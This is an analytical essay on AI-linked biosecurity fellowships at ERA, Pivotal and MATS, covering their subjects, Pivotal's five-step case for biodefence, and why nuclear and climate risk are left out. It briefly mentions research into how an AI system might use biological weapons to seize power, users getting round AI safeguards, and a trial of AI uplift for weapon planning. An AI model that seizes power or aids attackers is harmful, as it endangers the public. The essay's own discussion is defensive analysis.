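ERA's one subject in the last column is the use of AI for purposes such as early warning and contact tracing. Pivotal's six are protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, detection, medical countermeasures, mirror life and planning the response to an attack. DNA screening at MATS could be classified either way, because it has to catch both familiar pathogens and ones that AI has designed. Another reader might classify one or two subjects differently.

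These are counts of subjects, and some subjects may have attracted far more fellows than others. If Pivotal divided 20 fellows evenly among its eight subjects, about 15 would have worked on problems that would exist without AI. That would be more fellows than CERI's 2022 fellowship had working on biosecurity, nuclear and climate risk combined.

MATS has moved the other way. Its first mentors included Jacob Swett of Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that works to stop pathogens spreading. MATS's *Jacob Swett* page lists nine permitted areas, none of which depends on AI. They include air filtration, nasal sprays and far-UVC, ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs. The winter 2027 list in MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* omits Swett's stream. It names nine biosecurity streams, seven of which also appear in the main experimental track for AI safety. The other two are on drugs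 and physical defences.

Aman Patel and Adin Richards, both of Coefficient Giving, lead the stream on physical defences. In MATS's *Aman Patel, Adin Richards*, they suggest measuring how well household fans and improvised filters clean the air, comparing materials for makeshift shelters, and looking for flaws in instructions for turning a room at home into a cleanroom. They also welcome research on how an AI system might use biological weapons to seize power.

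This work is at an early stage. Chris Bakerlee's *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* (2026) sets the goal of a home cleanroom that cuts airborne particles at least a thousandfold for a week or more when untrained people follow the instructions. Bakerlee's colleagues had used tape and towels to cut the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold.

### Pivotal's case for biodefence

Pivotal gave its reasons in *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* (2026), which draws heavily on the thinking of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. It starts from the view that nearly all the existential risk from biology comes from engineered pathogens. Natural diseases evolve to spread, not to kill everyone, and humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. That record is good evidence about extinction but says much less about catastrophes that humanity would survive.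 From there the argument has five steps:

1. AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use its model Claude Opus 4 produced much better plans than those with only the internet, a 2.53-fold improvement on the trial's scoring.
2. Prevention will sometimes fail. Users find ways round the safeguards on AI models, and anyone can alter a model that its developer has released openly. The safeguards have to work every time, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.
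3. Physical defences can work against a pathogen that nobody has seen before, because it can enter the body only through the air, through food and drink, or by touch. But they take a long time to build. Someone using AI might design a pathogen in weeks, whereas it takes months to get respirators to a country's critical workers and years to install air filtration.
4. So few people work on these defences that a single cohort of 20 or more could greatly enlarge the field.
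5. The work is a hedge alongside AI safety. A very capable and well-behaved AI might one day automate biodefence, and a misaligned superintelligence might make it irrelevant. Pivotal expects a dangerous period before either, somewhere in the next 3 to 15 years.

Pivotal also raises doubts about its own case. AI might help defenders substantially before it helps attackers much, in which case the urgency is overstated. The field may also be too small to supply enough mentors for large cohorts in future.

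The evidence for the first step is limited because Anthropic's trial measured plans on paper, and a person with an excellent plan can still fail in the laboratory. Better evidence may come from Active Site, which offers a MATS stream and expected to have data from a new study of novices, including their chat logs and weekly laboratory notes, according to MATS's *Active Site*.

Richard Moulange, a former ERA research manager who now works on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, disagrees about who the likely attackers are. He told Wiblin that the field had worried too much about whether AI helps novices and invested too little in defensive technology. The second point matters more here, because a good mask protects its wearer whether the pathogen came from a terrorist, a government or a careless scientist. Pivotal could therefore be wrong about novices and still be right to train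 people in biodefence, but its claim that the next few years matter so much would be weaker.

### Can a fellowship supply the missing people?

The fourth step is weaker. Suppose half of Pivotal's 20 fellows get biosecurity jobs, as at ERA, and half of those would have got one anyway. The fellowship has then added five people. That expands a specialism of fewer than 30 by at least a sixth, which is well worth nine weeks' work but far less than 20 new specialists would provide.

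The training also fits poorly with the field's need for project leaders. Pivotal expects most fellows to produce a paper or policy brief, whereas one of Bakerlee's goals is for at least three countries to have enough respirators for all their critical workers by the end of 2027. Pivotal did recruit people with practical experience as well as researchers, and it offers strong projects up to two more months of funding. Even so, the fellowship may do more good by finding people who could later lead a project of the kind Bakerlee wants.

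Funding, at least, is available for biosecurity work. Early in 2026 Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals and said it expected to award more than $100 million in grants that year. It also offers separate funding for people changing careers. A participant in the discussion *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more* had also heard from leading specialists that funding was available.

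Pivotal's worry about mentors looks justified. At least four of its 17 mentors also appear on MATS's lists for autumn 2026 or winter 2027, and a fifth, Chris Stamper, is one of ERA's research managers. According to Braithwaite, SPAR and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative have also added biosecurity. If all these programmes approach the same few specialists, another fellowship will add fewer well-supervised projects than it has places.

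Secrecy had made biosecurity training hard to run. The new programmes have eased this problem somewhat with rules that let newcomers work on sensitive questions. MATS's biosecurity fellows agree on publication rules with their mentors early on. Fourth Eon, a MATS mentor organisation that works on DNA screening, requires its fellows to sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their work for review before publishing.

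### Why not nuclear or climate?

ERA, Pivotal and MATS did not explain in their 2026 calls why they left out nuclear and climate risk. But much of Pivotal's argument for biosecurity would also support work on nuclear war. Deterrence could fail, food reserves take years to build, and few people study how to survive a nuclear winter.

The argument that AI could help an attacker doesn't fit nuclear or climate risk well. A terrorist with a chatbot's help would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which is far harder to get than the materials for many biological experiments. AI could raise nuclear risk in other ways, for instance through mistakes in early-warning systems, which Peter Rautenbach studied at CERI in 2022. But those systems belong to a few governments' militaries, and outsiders could test little of them in ten weeks. Climate change has no attacker for AI to assist, and the most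 extreme warming would probably come after the 3 to 15 years that Pivotal is concerned about.

Funding shows the same pattern. Coefficient Giving justified its 2026 biosecurity call largely by AI, which it said could help people seeking new weapons and might itself misuse biotechnology. It also mentioned mirror bacteria as a separate danger. Nuclear and climate risk were not among its focus areas. The call came too late to explain ERA's decision, since ERA had closed applications for its AIxBio fellowship in November 2025. In Cambridge, the Hub's persistence probably mattered more. If two people had spent those years running a nuclear reading group and recruiting mentors, ERA might have had a nuclear partner as well.

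Few of the programmes cover nuclear or climate risk. None of MATS's seven tracks for winter 2027 covers either field. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 project titles from its AI fellowship, on subjects from deceptive models to criminal liability for companies, and none concerns nuclear weapons or climate. A study of AI in nuclear command could presumably still qualify as AI governance, and Chicago's fellowship remains the clearest place for such a project.

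MATS does, however, encourage applications from specialists with a background in nuclear policy, provided they know enough about the technology to work on AI. Their experience is relevant because any treaty limiting AI would need inspectors to check what happens inside data centres, much as they now check nuclear sites. ERA's *About the Fellowship* lists this kind of verification under one of the three streams for winter 2027. This is only partly good for the nuclear field, because specialists who join a programme spend their time there on AI.

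Something similar happened to at least one student of global risk in general. Ben Robinson was taking Cambridge's new master's degree in global risk and resilience when he joined ERA's winter 2026 cohort in technical AI governance, according to ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*. He had already worked on AI policy for two years, so ERA did not draw him away from another risk.

A little preparation for nuclear war may return as part of biosecurity. Bakerlee wants at least three large industrial economies to increase their food stockpiles by a quarter, because mirror bacteria in the environment could make outdoor farming impossible for a year or more. The same food would also keep people alive in a nuclear winter. One of SERI's 2021 fellows, who studied what people could eat after a catastrophe that blocked out the sun, could now make a reasonable case for a place on a biodefence programme.

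ERA and MATS, then, now take on a risk field chiefly because of its link to AI. MATS told applicants that it was launching the biosecurity track because AI had changed the threat, and it wanted work that could make a difference within 6 to 12 months. Pivotal's biodefence fellowship is less strict about the link. AI is much of the reason for its urgency, but a fellow can spend all nine weeks on air filters. Nuclear weapons also have a connection with AI, but that has not been enough to get them a track of their own.
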